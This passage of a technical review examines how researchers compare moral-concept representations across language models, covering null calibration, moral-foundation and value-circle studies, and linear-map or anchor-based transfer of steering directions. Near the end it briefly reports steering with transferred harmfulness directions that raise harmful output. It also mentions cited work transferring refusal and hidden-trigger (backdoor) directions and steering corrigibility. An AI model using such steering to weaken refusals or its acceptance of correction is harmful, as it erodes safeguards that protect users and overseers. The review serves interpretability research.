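### Correcting for chance by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction, called null calibration, that works for any of these measures and also accounts for the search over layers:

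1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the texts in model B, so that model A's activation for one text is now paired with model B's activation for another. Use the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and record the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
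6. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Here $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The p-value is the share of all 201 scores that are at least as high as $s$. Since $s$ is one of the 201, the p-value can't be lower than 1/201.

Shuffling breaks only the correspondence between the models and leaves each model's activations unchanged, so it reproduces the inflation caused by the models' widths and effective dimensions. Repeating the full search over layer pairs for each shuffle also reproduces the inflation from choosing the best pair. Correcting each pair's score separately and then taking the highest isn't enough, because the highest corrected score still rises with the number of layers.

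In the earlier example of two models that share half their variance, the uncorrected CKA for one pair of layers is 0.9585 and the threshold would be about 0.9453. The calibrated score is 0.24, close to the true value of 0.25.

A calibrated score above zero shows only that the models have something in common. Two language models given the same English sentences easily meet that standard, because both will encode topic, length and vocabulary. Suppose the 240 texts consist of 40 about each of six foundations, and the two models' representations share only a grouping by foundation. Each text's ten neighbours would then be a random choice from the 39 others about the same foundation, and the expected overlap would be 10/39, or 0.26. This is about six times the chance level of 0.04, but it could come entirely from topic words such as "boss" and "obey".

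A stricter test shuffles texts only within each foundation, which raises the chance level to 0.26 and checks whether the models agree on distinctions finer than the foundations. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles whenever items come in groups, because the usual guarantees assume that any two items can be swapped. Items in moral datasets usually come in groups, and often in matched pairs as well.

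### What remains of general convergence

Several 2026 papers use these corrections to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compare language models with image, video or audio models on general content, such as Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They show how well the measures work and what to expect of models in general, but none of them tests moral concepts.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs, each made up of a language model and an image model, on 1,024 captioned pictures. They asked how strongly each measure rose with the language model's ability:

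| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours ($k$ = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After the correction, the trend in CKA largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the models do have global structure in common, but the correction removed most of the evidence that this global similarity grows as models improve.

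They also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close items and is sensitive to exactly how close they are. Its scores were near 1 before calibration and near 0 after. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

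*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and uses only which items are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper builds a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two models' trees share.

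By this measure too, all 204 model pairs scored above chance, and similarity generally rose with model size. Tree scores and neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. You et al. conclude that models share relations at both local and global scales.

The two measures overlap by construction, though, because the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 items, these links make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may be short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about how models arrange distant items than the word "global" suggests.

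They then tested distances directly. They kept the same shared links but gave each one a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge, after putting both models' distances on a common scale:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

In this formula, $\tau$ sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained at three settings.

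| $\tau$ | Weight if the distances differ by 10 percent | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.001 | 6% | 5% |

Some of this drop is inevitable, because a stricter rule lowers any imperfect score. The link with model size also weakened, which is more informative. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and the neighbour score fell from 0.74 at the most tolerant setting to 0.29 at the strictest ($\tau = 0.0001$). The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. For moral concepts, this suggests comparing which concepts are close, or how their similarities rank, before expecting two models to have the same cosine similarities.

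Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how much even shared neighbours show about the similarity of two models. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent, and they may not be very similar to it. Two models can agree on them just because the collection contains no closer matches. In a larger collection, an image model might match a photo of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

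Enlarging the collection to 15 million captioned images reduced the overlap between an image model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was instead set at 1 percent of the collection. The models' representations are evidently similar for broad categories and much less similar for fine distinctions within them.

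The task getting harder doesn't fully explain this drop, because two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA agreed on an item's single nearest neighbour about 60 percent of the time, and this barely changed as the collection grew from about a thousand items to a million. These figures help to interpret the score of 0.16, whose meaning Huh and colleagues left open. Chance for their test is about 0.01, so the similarity is real, but much lower than that between two closely related language models.

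Koepke and colleagues had another model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The similarity between image and language models rose with caption length but levelled off by 100 to 250 words, below the level found between image models. It reached 83 to 92 percent of that level when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent with RSA. CKA was probably higher because three directions of variation carried 80 percent of its weight, so it mostly reflected the broad layout on which the models agreed.

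Language models agreed with one another much more closely. Within each ImageNet category, six language models from different families ranked the similarities between captions in nearly the same order, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. The captions describe visible things at length, and the models may have learned from much of the same text, both of which could raise the scores. Even so, the scores suggest that beating chance is too easy a standard for moral concepts, because an RSA score of 0.7 on moral texts could be far above chance and still show much less agreement than these models showed on captions.

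## Repeating one test across model families, sizes and training stages

Most studies of moral representations run one extraction procedure on many models and compare the results, rather than applying these similarity measures to pairs of models. As with separately trained probes, success in every model shows that each one contains the information, but not that the models organize it in the same way.

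### Five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues ran an unusually thorough study of this kind, covering 14 models. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B, where B means billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B.

The dataset combines the Moral Foundations Vignettes with new ones written by another language model, with just over 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five foundations and for breaches of convention. People rated the old and new vignettes as about equally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale). At every layer, the direction for a foundation is the difference between the mean activations for its vignettes and for the breaches of convention.

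To test the directions on ordinary writing, they projected Reddit posts onto them. People had already labelled these posts by foundation. For each foundation, they measured how far its posts' scores lay from those of non-moral posts:

$$\tilde W_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $W_1$ is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. Dividing by the spread makes the result comparable between models whose activations differ in size. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the result is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

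Yu and colleagues tested seven base models on five foundations and found separation in all 35 combinations, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores follow bell curves, a distance of 0.71 means that a random post about the foundation outscores a random non-moral post 69 percent of the time. At a distance of 0.16, it does so about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Every base model therefore seems to contain some information about every foundation, but some of the directions barely separate real posts about a foundation from non-moral ones.

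The lowest figures may also be too high. Each comes from the layer with the largest distance, and $W_1$ can't be negative, so even an unrelated direction would score above zero at its best layer. Moral and non-moral posts probably also differ in length and topic, and a random direction could reflect those differences. Yu and colleagues don't report the best-layer score for random directions, so we can't tell how much of a distance like 0.16 is specific to the foundation.

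The search also skipped layers where posts about a foundation scored below non-moral posts, the reverse of the expected order. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at 33 percent of layers, averaged over the foundations. A direction that fits the vignettes can therefore point the wrong way for Reddit posts, and a model can still count as a success as long as one layer works.

One check on valence used a word-based sentiment tool that scores text from −1 to 1. The loyalty vignettes averaged +0.21, the authority vignettes −0.19 and the breaches of convention +0.01, so the moral vignettes are not all worded more negatively than the breaches of convention. But a word-based tool can score a scene wrongly. In one vignette, a teenager laughs loudly at a person fumbling with groceries, and "laughing" is usually a pleasant word.

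### Where the families differ

Among the base models, Qwen2.5-7B separated the foundations most strongly, with an average distance of 0.59 and the highest single distance, 0.71 for sanctity. Across the seven models, authority was typically the easiest foundation to separate (median distance 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24). These rankings stayed the same when Yu and colleagues replaced the distance with two other measures of separation.

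They also steered all 14 models and recorded their answers to a moral questionnaire. The maximum steering strength was 0.2, or 20 percent of the typical activation size. The slope in the table below is the change in a foundation's score, on a scale from 1 to 5, per unit of steering strength. A slope of 1.42 therefore means a change of about 0.28 points at maximum strength.

| Model | Separation after instruction tuning | Steering slope after instruction tuning |
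|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care up by 0.35 | Up from 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity up by 0.25 | Up from 0.13 to 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five foundations down, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Down by a factor of about 2 to 4 |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3-30B | Smaller changes, mostly down | Down by a factor of about 2 to 4 |

Separation in Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, shifting by no more than 0.14 for any foundation. But instruction tuning made the directions more consistent in both Llama models. The share of layers where they pointed the wrong way fell from 33 to 4 percent in the 8B model and from 25 to 3 percent in the 70B model.

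The increases in separation are more convincing than the decreases, because Yu and colleagues measured both versions at the layer that was best for the base model, which puts the tuned version at a disadvantage. But the decreases in Qwen are probably not due only to this choice, since the highest separation at any layer was also typically lower or about the same in the tuned Qwen2.5 models as in the base models.

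In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering raised the foundation's score roughly in proportion to the steering strength. This count is less impressive than it looks, because a small push along almost any direction changes a model's answers roughly in proportion, and a random direction would raise the score at about half of the layers. Yu and colleagues searched every layer for one where the score rose nearly linearly, and they don't report the same search for random directions. The differences in slope between the families are more informative than the count.

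The families also differ in which layers separate the foundations most clearly. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation grows steadily towards the last layers, while in the 14B and 32B versions the directions often reverse in the middle layers. A second analysis used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the foundation directions were most similar to individual features near the middle of the model, at layer 19 in the base version and layer 15 in the tuned version. In the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity was high at layer 3, dipped, and peaked again at layer 23. In the base version of Qwen3-30B, it rose sharply only near the end.

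Some of this contrast could come from the autoencoders. Different teams trained them on different text, and their dictionaries range from about 33,000 to 131,000 features. Still, the profiles are a reason not to assume that two models' middle layers correspond.

The clearest difference between models comes from a test of steering's side effects. Yu and colleagues steered models along a direction from authority to care and asked them about their broader values and politics. Research on people predicts seven changes, such as more concern for others, less attachment to tradition and more liberal politics. All seven occurred in four models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but only one occurred in the base version of Qwen3-30B and none in the base version of Mistral-7B. Some of the seven outcomes overlap and some of the changes are tiny, but steering along the "same" direction clearly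 doesn't have the same side effects in every model.

### How the foundations relate to one another

An appendix comes closest to comparing the models' arrangements. For each pair of foundations, Yu and colleagues extracted a direction from one to the other and measured how well it separated the matching Reddit posts. Three patterns recurred:

- Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, at distances from 0.06 to 0.27.
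- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. The exceptions were the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B.
- Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its distance from authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority.

This is some evidence of a shared arrangement, but 14 models don't provide 14 independent tests. If we count each base model and its tuned version as one case, the fairness pattern holds in six cases out of seven. Seven coin tosses would give six or more heads about 6 percent of the time, and the seven cases aren't fully independent either, since three are different sizes of Qwen2.5. Yu and colleagues show all ten distances for every model but don't correlate one model's distances with another's.

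The distances are hard to interpret. Each comes from the layer where that pair separates best, so a model's ten distances may come from several layers, and the arrangement they describe may not exist at any one of them. A small distance between loyalty and authority, for example, could also mean either that the two are close together in the model or that the direction from the vignettes doesn't work on Reddit posts. The second explanation is plausible for loyalty, which was also the hardest foundation to separate from non-moral posts.

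The three patterns don't fit the individualizing and binding groups. Care and sanctity are each separate from the other foundations, and fairness, loyalty and authority lie between them. Yu and colleagues point out that these two groups are not stable across human cultures either. They write in their abstract that models distinguish the foundations in line with human judgements, but this refers to the labelled posts rather than to the relations the theory predicts.

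*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the probe study of OLMo models, describes the relations differently. It treats all six foundations as distinct directions and care and sanctity as the most consistent pairing, whereas Yu and colleagues describe loyalty and authority as nearly collapsed into one. The two studies measured different things:

| | Yu and colleagues | *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* |
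|---|---|---|
| Contrast | One foundation with another | Each foundation with its own neutral twins |
| Activation | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Measure | How well a direction separates Reddit posts | Cosine between probe directions |
| Layer | The best one for each pair | The same one for all pairs |

Subtracting one foundation's average from another's removes everything they share, so a small distance means that little distinguishes them. Cosine similarity also reflects what they share. In OLMo-2 1B, loyalty and authority have a cosine of 0.33 at layer 7, the highest of any pair, but this is still an angle of 71 degrees. The same pair can therefore look nearly identical by distance and distinct by cosine.

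The OLMo cosines fit the arrangement in the 14 models fairly well. Fairness is closer to authority than to care at all three layers for which the paper reports cosines. Yu and colleagues left out liberty, and the other five foundations can form ten groups of three. At layers 7 and 15, the group with the highest average cosine is fairness, loyalty and authority. At layer 0, where the directions are less stable, it is loyalty, authority and sanctity. This is weak evidence, because a given group would come first one time in ten by chance, but it comes from a different model family, different texts and a different estimator.

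### Comparing models with a human template

Another approach is to compare every model with one fixed pattern. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which places values on a circle. Compatible values, such as caring for those close to you and concern for all people, are next to each other, while conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, are on opposite sides. The study's version has 20 values, some of which, such as pleasure and achievement, are not especially moral.

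If two values are $k$ steps apart on the circle, their predicted similarity is

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

The theory's predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the way round the circle, and −1 for opposites. To extract each value's direction, Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one that doesn't. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each, computed the 190 pairwise cosines, and took their rank correlation with the predicted similarities. This is representational similarity analysis (RSA), but it compares the model with the theory's predictions instead of with a second model.

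They tried several ways of extracting the directions, and these mattered a great deal:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation for the value, with no contrast | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Difference in means between sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Vector optimised to make the value's answers more likely | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
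| Vector trained to make the model prefer those answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The last two methods train a vector to produce the desired output instead of deriving it from the texts' activations. Many different vectors can make a model pick a given answer, and training may find one that has little to do with how the model represents the value. Two models could therefore share an arrangement that does not show up when their optimised vectors are compared. Both vectors were still effective in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, where they raised the rate of value-aligned answers by 9 to 10 percentage points, compared with 12 for the difference in means.

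The arrangement also appeared in the models' behaviour. Steering towards one value with vectors from contrasting activations tended to strengthen neighbouring values on the circle and weaken opposing ones. The side effects of the optimised vectors followed this pattern much less closely.

Abootorabi and colleagues report p-values as low as one in ten trillion, but these assume the 190 cosines are independent. In a test that shuffles the value names, a correlation of 0.5 would probably still be significant, but one of 0.2 might not be.

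The texts may also account for part of the match. People had labelled many of the arguments with several values, so the directions for two related values can come from overlapping sets of arguments. The researchers repeated the analysis using single-label arguments wherever they had enough, and these made up about half of the new set. The correlation for the difference in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B. Rewording all the questions and answers made almost no difference. Overlapping labels would push every model towards the same arrangement, so they could also make two models look alike.

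In a smaller test on moral foundations, the difference-in-means directions in both base models had cosines about 0.10 higher within the individualizing and binding groups than between them. This seems to conflict with the arrangement in the 14 models. However, Abootorabi and colleagues used a revised version of the theory that divides fairness into equality and proportionality and counts proportionality as binding. If a general fairness direction mostly reflects proportionality, we would expect it to lie near authority. The test is also weak, because six foundations can be split into groups of two and four in only 15 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.07.

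*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports a similar comparison with ten Schwartz values. It reduced the directions to two dimensions, then rotated and scaled the layout to fit the theory's circle. For the theory's four broad groups of values, the fit explained 60 to 70 percent of the variation. If that fit used one point per group, random layouts would reach 60 percent about a third of the time. The match for all ten values was better than chance.

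### What closeness to a template implies

Suppose two models' tables of cosines correlate with the same template at $r_A$ and $r_B$. The correlation between the two models can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_A r_B \pm \sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}$$

Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B have correlations of 0.46 and 0.50 with the template, so their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.54 to just under 1. The two models could be almost identical or could largely disagree, because a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained, and comparing each model with the template doesn't show whether they share that remainder.

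| Both models' correlation with the template | Lowest possible correlation between them | If their remainders are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.71 | About 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |

Two models' correlations with the template, $r_A$ and $r_B$, guarantee a positive correlation between the models only if $r_A^2 + r_B^2$ is greater than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each must be above about 0.71. No pair of models in the study came close. Two models that match the template poorly could still agree with each other, since they could depart from the theory in exactly the same way. Abootorabi and colleagues already have the 190 cosines for each model, so they could correlate the models directly.

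### The effect of size

Larger models matched Schwartz's circle better in all three families for which Abootorabi and colleagues tested several sizes with the difference in means:

| Family | Correlation with the template, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8B), 0.34 (2B), 0.41 (4B), 0.46 (9B) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.13 (1B), 0.30 (4B), 0.41 (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7B), 0.31 (14B), 0.33 (32B) |

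Family matters at least as much as size. Qwen2.5-32B matches the template no better than Qwen3.5-2B, which is a sixteenth as large. Small differences between families may not mean much, though. Llama-3.1-8B has a correlation of 0.37 in these results but 0.50 in the paper's comparison of methods, even though both used the same method. That gap is larger than the one here between Llama and Mistral-7B, which scored 0.32.

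Yu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the same Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-7B separated the foundations best, and the 14B and 32B versions separated them less strongly and less consistently. Llama-3.1-70B separated the foundations about as strongly as the 8B version, but its directions were more consistent across layers. The ranking of families also differs between the studies. Qwen2.5-7B separated the foundations most strongly of the seven base models, but in the other study it matched Schwartz's circle less well than Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B did.

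These results are compatible, because a model can separate each concept clearly and still arrange the concepts in an unexpected way. Moral geometry therefore improves with size on some measures but not on others. The results also leave open whether larger models are more like one another in their moral representations. On general content, larger models do seem more alike in which items they place close together.

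### The effect of training stage

Much of the structure comes from text prediction. All seven base models in the study of 14 models separated the foundations to some degree, and the base version of Qwen3.5-9B matched Schwartz's circle better than its tuned version did. The structure can also appear early in training. Reblitz-Richardson found that probes for all six foundations in OLMo-2 1B had reached perfect accuracy on a small test set by step 3,000.

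The evidence on instruction tuning is more mixed. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that it weakens the human-like arrangement of values, and the fall from 0.46 to 0.24 is large, but they tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family. Yu and colleagues also found that separation was mostly weaker after tuning in Qwen models, but it was stronger for some foundations in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The loss may therefore reflect how Qwen's developers tune their models rather than instruction tuning in general. Running the Schwartz test on a tuned Llama model would help settle this.

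Tuning may also change which foundations are clearest. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the loyalty and fairness directions were close to individual autoencoder features, while in the tuned version the care and sanctity directions were closest. This fits the increase in care's separation, but the two versions' autoencoders had different designs and training text, which could also account for the change.

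The evidence is mixed on whether tuning makes models from different families more alike. Tuning makes care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and harder in Qwen2.5-7B, so the families become less alike in how strongly they represent it. But some families may become more alike in how they arrange the foundations. The tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B all place fairness, loyalty and authority close together, with no distance above 0.29. Yu and colleagues suggest that training rewards compliance, which could draw these three foundations together. They could test for convergence by correlating the ten distances across base models from different families, doing the same for the tuned versions, and checking which correlations are higher.

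## Transferring a direction from one model to another

Correlating two models' tables of distances can show that the models arrange moral concepts alike. A stricter test is to convert a direction from model A into model B's coordinates and check whether it still works there, either for scoring texts or for steering B's answers. If moral directions passed this test, developers could label moral examples once and reuse the resulting directions in every new model.

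A transferred direction should ideally perform as well as B's "native" direction, which is extracted from B's activations in the usual way, and should at least perform better than a random direction of the same length.

### Fitting a linear map

The most common method gives both models the same texts and finds the matrix $T$ that best turns A's activations into B's:

$$T = \arg\min_{T'} \sum_i \|h^B_i - h^A_i T'\|^2, \qquad v_B = v_A T$$

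Here $h^A_i$ and $h^B_i$ are the two models' activations for text $i$, and $v_A$ is the direction to transfer. $T$ doesn't have to be square, so the models can differ in width. In the earlier example, where model B's vectors are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, the vectors for cruelty and hammer are enough to determine $T$. $T$ then maps A's vector for betrayal, (0.8, 0.6), to B's, (−0.6, 0.8).

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to expect a linear map to work. A model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix $\Lambda$ to get a score for each possible next token. Suppose two models of equal width always give the same scores. Writing activations as columns,

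$$\Lambda_B h^B = \Lambda_A h^A \quad\Rightarrow\quad h^B = \Lambda_B^{+}\Lambda_A\, h^A$$

where $\Lambda_B^{+}$ undoes $\Lambda_B$. Under mild conditions, an invertible linear map therefore connects the two models' final activations. (If the last step also adds a constant to each score, the map can include an offset, which cancels out of a direction because a direction is a difference.) Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models that roughly agree. But both versions concern the final layer, and most moral directions come from earlier ones, so whether a linear map works there is a matter for experiment.

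As with canonical correlation analysis, a linear map can almost always fit perfectly when there are fewer texts than dimensions. If researchers fit $T$ on the same texts that define the concept, it will therefore turn A's difference in means into B's:

$$v_A T = \text{mean}(h^A_{\text{right}})\,T - \text{mean}(h^A_{\text{wrong}})\,T = \text{mean}(h^B_{\text{right}}) - \text{mean}(h^B_{\text{wrong}}) = v_B$$

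The procedure only recomputes B's native direction, and it would do so even if the two models represented morality in unrelated ways. A fair test has to fit the map on other texts.

### Describing a direction with anchors

The other method avoids fitting a map. It describes a direction by its cosine with a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors, in the way *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* introduced for individual items. Let $\hat a_i$ be a model's activation for anchor $i$, after subtracting the average over all the anchors and scaling the result to length 1. A direction $v$ of length 1 then has the coordinates

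$$c = (\hat a_1 \cdot v,\; \hat a_2 \cdot v,\; \dots,\; \hat a_N \cdot v)$$

Every model produces a list of $N$ numbers, whatever its width, so researchers can compute the cosine between two models' lists. To steer model B, they convert the list back into a direction by adding up B's own anchor vectors, weighted by the coordinates:

$$v_B = \sum_i c_i\, \hat a^B_i$$

The conversion back is not exact. With cruelty and betrayal as the anchors in the rotation example, and without subtracting the average, the hammer vector has coordinates (0, 0.6) in both models. Converting these coordinates back in model B gives (−0.36, 0.48). The cosine between this vector and B's true hammer vector, (−1, 0), is only 0.6, because the two anchors are too similar to each other for the conversion to recover the direction.

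A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, while anchor coordinates match only if the angles are the same in both models. Lee and Kondor's result allows for stretching, so even two models with identical outputs could have different anchor coordinates. Low agreement between anchor coordinates is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than the failure of a well-fitted linear map.

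### Eleven concepts in three chat models

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to transfer directions among Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven concepts include happiness, fear, fairness, harmfulness, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction). For each concept, they steered a model with its own direction and with directions transferred from the other two models.

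For happiness, each model responded to 50 scenarios, such as learning that you will become a parent, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for how much happiness they expressed. For "fairness", each model received 50 requests for a clinical vignette of a patient with sarcoidosis, a lung disease. A lower count of vignettes containing the words "women" or "female" was treated as fairer. Each table cell for a transferred direction gives the results for the two source models.

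| Concept and target model | No steering | Native direction | Transferred, map fitted on the same concept | Transferred, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16, 8.92 | 6.34, 5.72 |
| Happiness, Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32, 7.66 | 3.88, 7.42 |
| Happiness, Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34, 7.72 | 6.68, 7.72 |
| Fairness, Llama 2 | 98% | 56% | 64%, 54% | 20%, 54% |
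| Fairness, Qwen2 | 44% | 50% | 42%, 38% | 30%, 40% |
| Fairness, Llama 3.1 | 92% | 36% | 52%, 54% | 66%, 44% |

Transferred happiness directions did better than native ones in five of six cases when the map was fitted on the same concept. This result is less impressive than it looks because the datasets contained at most 1,000 pairs of texts and the models have at least 3,584 dimensions, so the map could fit every text exactly. The happiness and fairness directions were principal components rather than differences in means, so the transferred directions don't exactly match the native ones, but the transferred happiness direction is still a combination of the target model's own activations for happy and sad prompts.

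The effect is clear for corrigibility because its direction is a difference in means. In Llama 2, the native direction raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 63.8 to 91.2 percent, and the transferred directions raised it to 91.4 percent. When Huang and colleagues fitted the map on another concept's texts, the transferred directions raised the probability to only 73.6 and 84.0 percent.

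The last column of the table is therefore the fairer test. The average gain in happiness over no steering was 3.4 points with the same-concept map and 1.3 points with the other map. Some of the drop could come from the steering strengths, which the researchers set by hand and differed between the two tests. Still, all six happiness scores were higher than without steering, three of them by more than a point, so the models seem to share some structure beyond the texts used to fit the map.

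The fairness results are weak evidence about fairness, because the score rewards a model for writing "female" less often. A model that described only men would get a perfect score. The 20 percent in the table counts as a success, although it is further from an even split than the native direction's 56 percent. In Qwen2, steering with the native direction moved the count from 44 percent to an even 50, which counts as a failure. A change in how often a model writes "female" is also very different from a moral judgement about unequal treatment.

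Harmfulness directions transferred too, and made the models give many more harmful answers, though usually fewer when the map came from another concept.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the map matters by replacing it with a random matrix, or by leaving it out when both models were Llamas. In 23 of 35 cases, the result was no better than without steering. This control covered corrigibility and six other concepts but not happiness, fairness, fear or harmfulness.

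Bello, Das and colleagues (*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, 2025) used linear maps with an offset to steer large models with directions from smaller ones. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, 2025) learned mappings among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and used them to transfer directions for refusing harmful requests and disabling hidden triggers. Neither study transferred a direction for right and wrong.

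### Ten contrasts in five model families

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) used 300 anchors to compare Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. For each of ten contrasts, which they call axes, they computed difference-in-means directions from 100 pairs of texts. The cosine between two models' anchor coordinates for the same axis averaged 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.19 between Gemma and the other four.

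Of the concepts in the table, toxicity and refusal are the closest to morality. The cosines are averages over pairs of models. The last two columns show results from a different test, in which Kim and Han trained a probe on the anchor coordinates of texts from four model families and tested it on the fifth. Each figure in those columns is the chance that the probe scores a positive text above a negative one. Guessing would give 0.5.

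| Axis | Texts compared | Cosine among the other four | Cosine with Gemma | Detection, average of the other four | Detection, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity | Toxic online comments and news articles | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | Maths word problems and non-maths exam questions | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
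| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Among the four similar families, refusal and toxicity match nearly as well as mathematics and better than sentiment. This ranking could come from differences in the texts, so it may not mean that models represent harm more similarly than pleasantness. Toxic comments and news articles differ in genre, topic and tone, so a direction that separates them may have little to do with toxicity. The mathematics contrast is also mostly one of topic. The sentiment contrast compares reviews with other reviews, which removes most of these cues and leaves a subtler difference. The harmful and harmless requests in the refusal contrast come from one dataset, which is better, but they still tend to be about different things.

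Comparing different datasets doesn't explain the overall pattern of high cosines. Among the four similar families, the average cosine is 0.81 for the four axes built from two datasets and 0.78 for the six built from one. Anger and joy, from a single dataset, match at 0.85, while scientific reasoning, from two, matches at only 0.57. With only ten axes, this is a rough check, and it can't show what the toxicity direction itself encodes. Comparing toxic comments with polite comments on the same articles would be a more direct test.

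The choice of anchors raises a further problem. Of the 300 anchors, 120 come from toxicity or safety datasets, compared with 40 from mathematics and 20 from film reviews. Suppose two models' harm directions both have a coordinate of about +0.3 on the 120 harm anchors and −0.2 on the other 180, and that the coordinates also vary within each group by about 0.1 in unrelated ways. The cosine between the two lists would be

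$$\frac{120 \times 0.3^2 + 180 \times 0.2^2}{120 \times 0.3^2 + 180 \times 0.2^2 + 300 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{18}{21} \approx 0.86$$

The two models would share only the distinction between harm anchors and the rest, yet their cosine would be almost the same as the one Kim and Han found for refusal and toxicity. Shuffling the anchors within each dataset would show how much of the real cosine depends on finer similarities. Kim and Han varied the number of anchors from 75 to 600, which hardly affected detection, but they always drew equal numbers from the same 15 datasets. They also chose each model's layer to maximise the cosines, which raises them somewhat.

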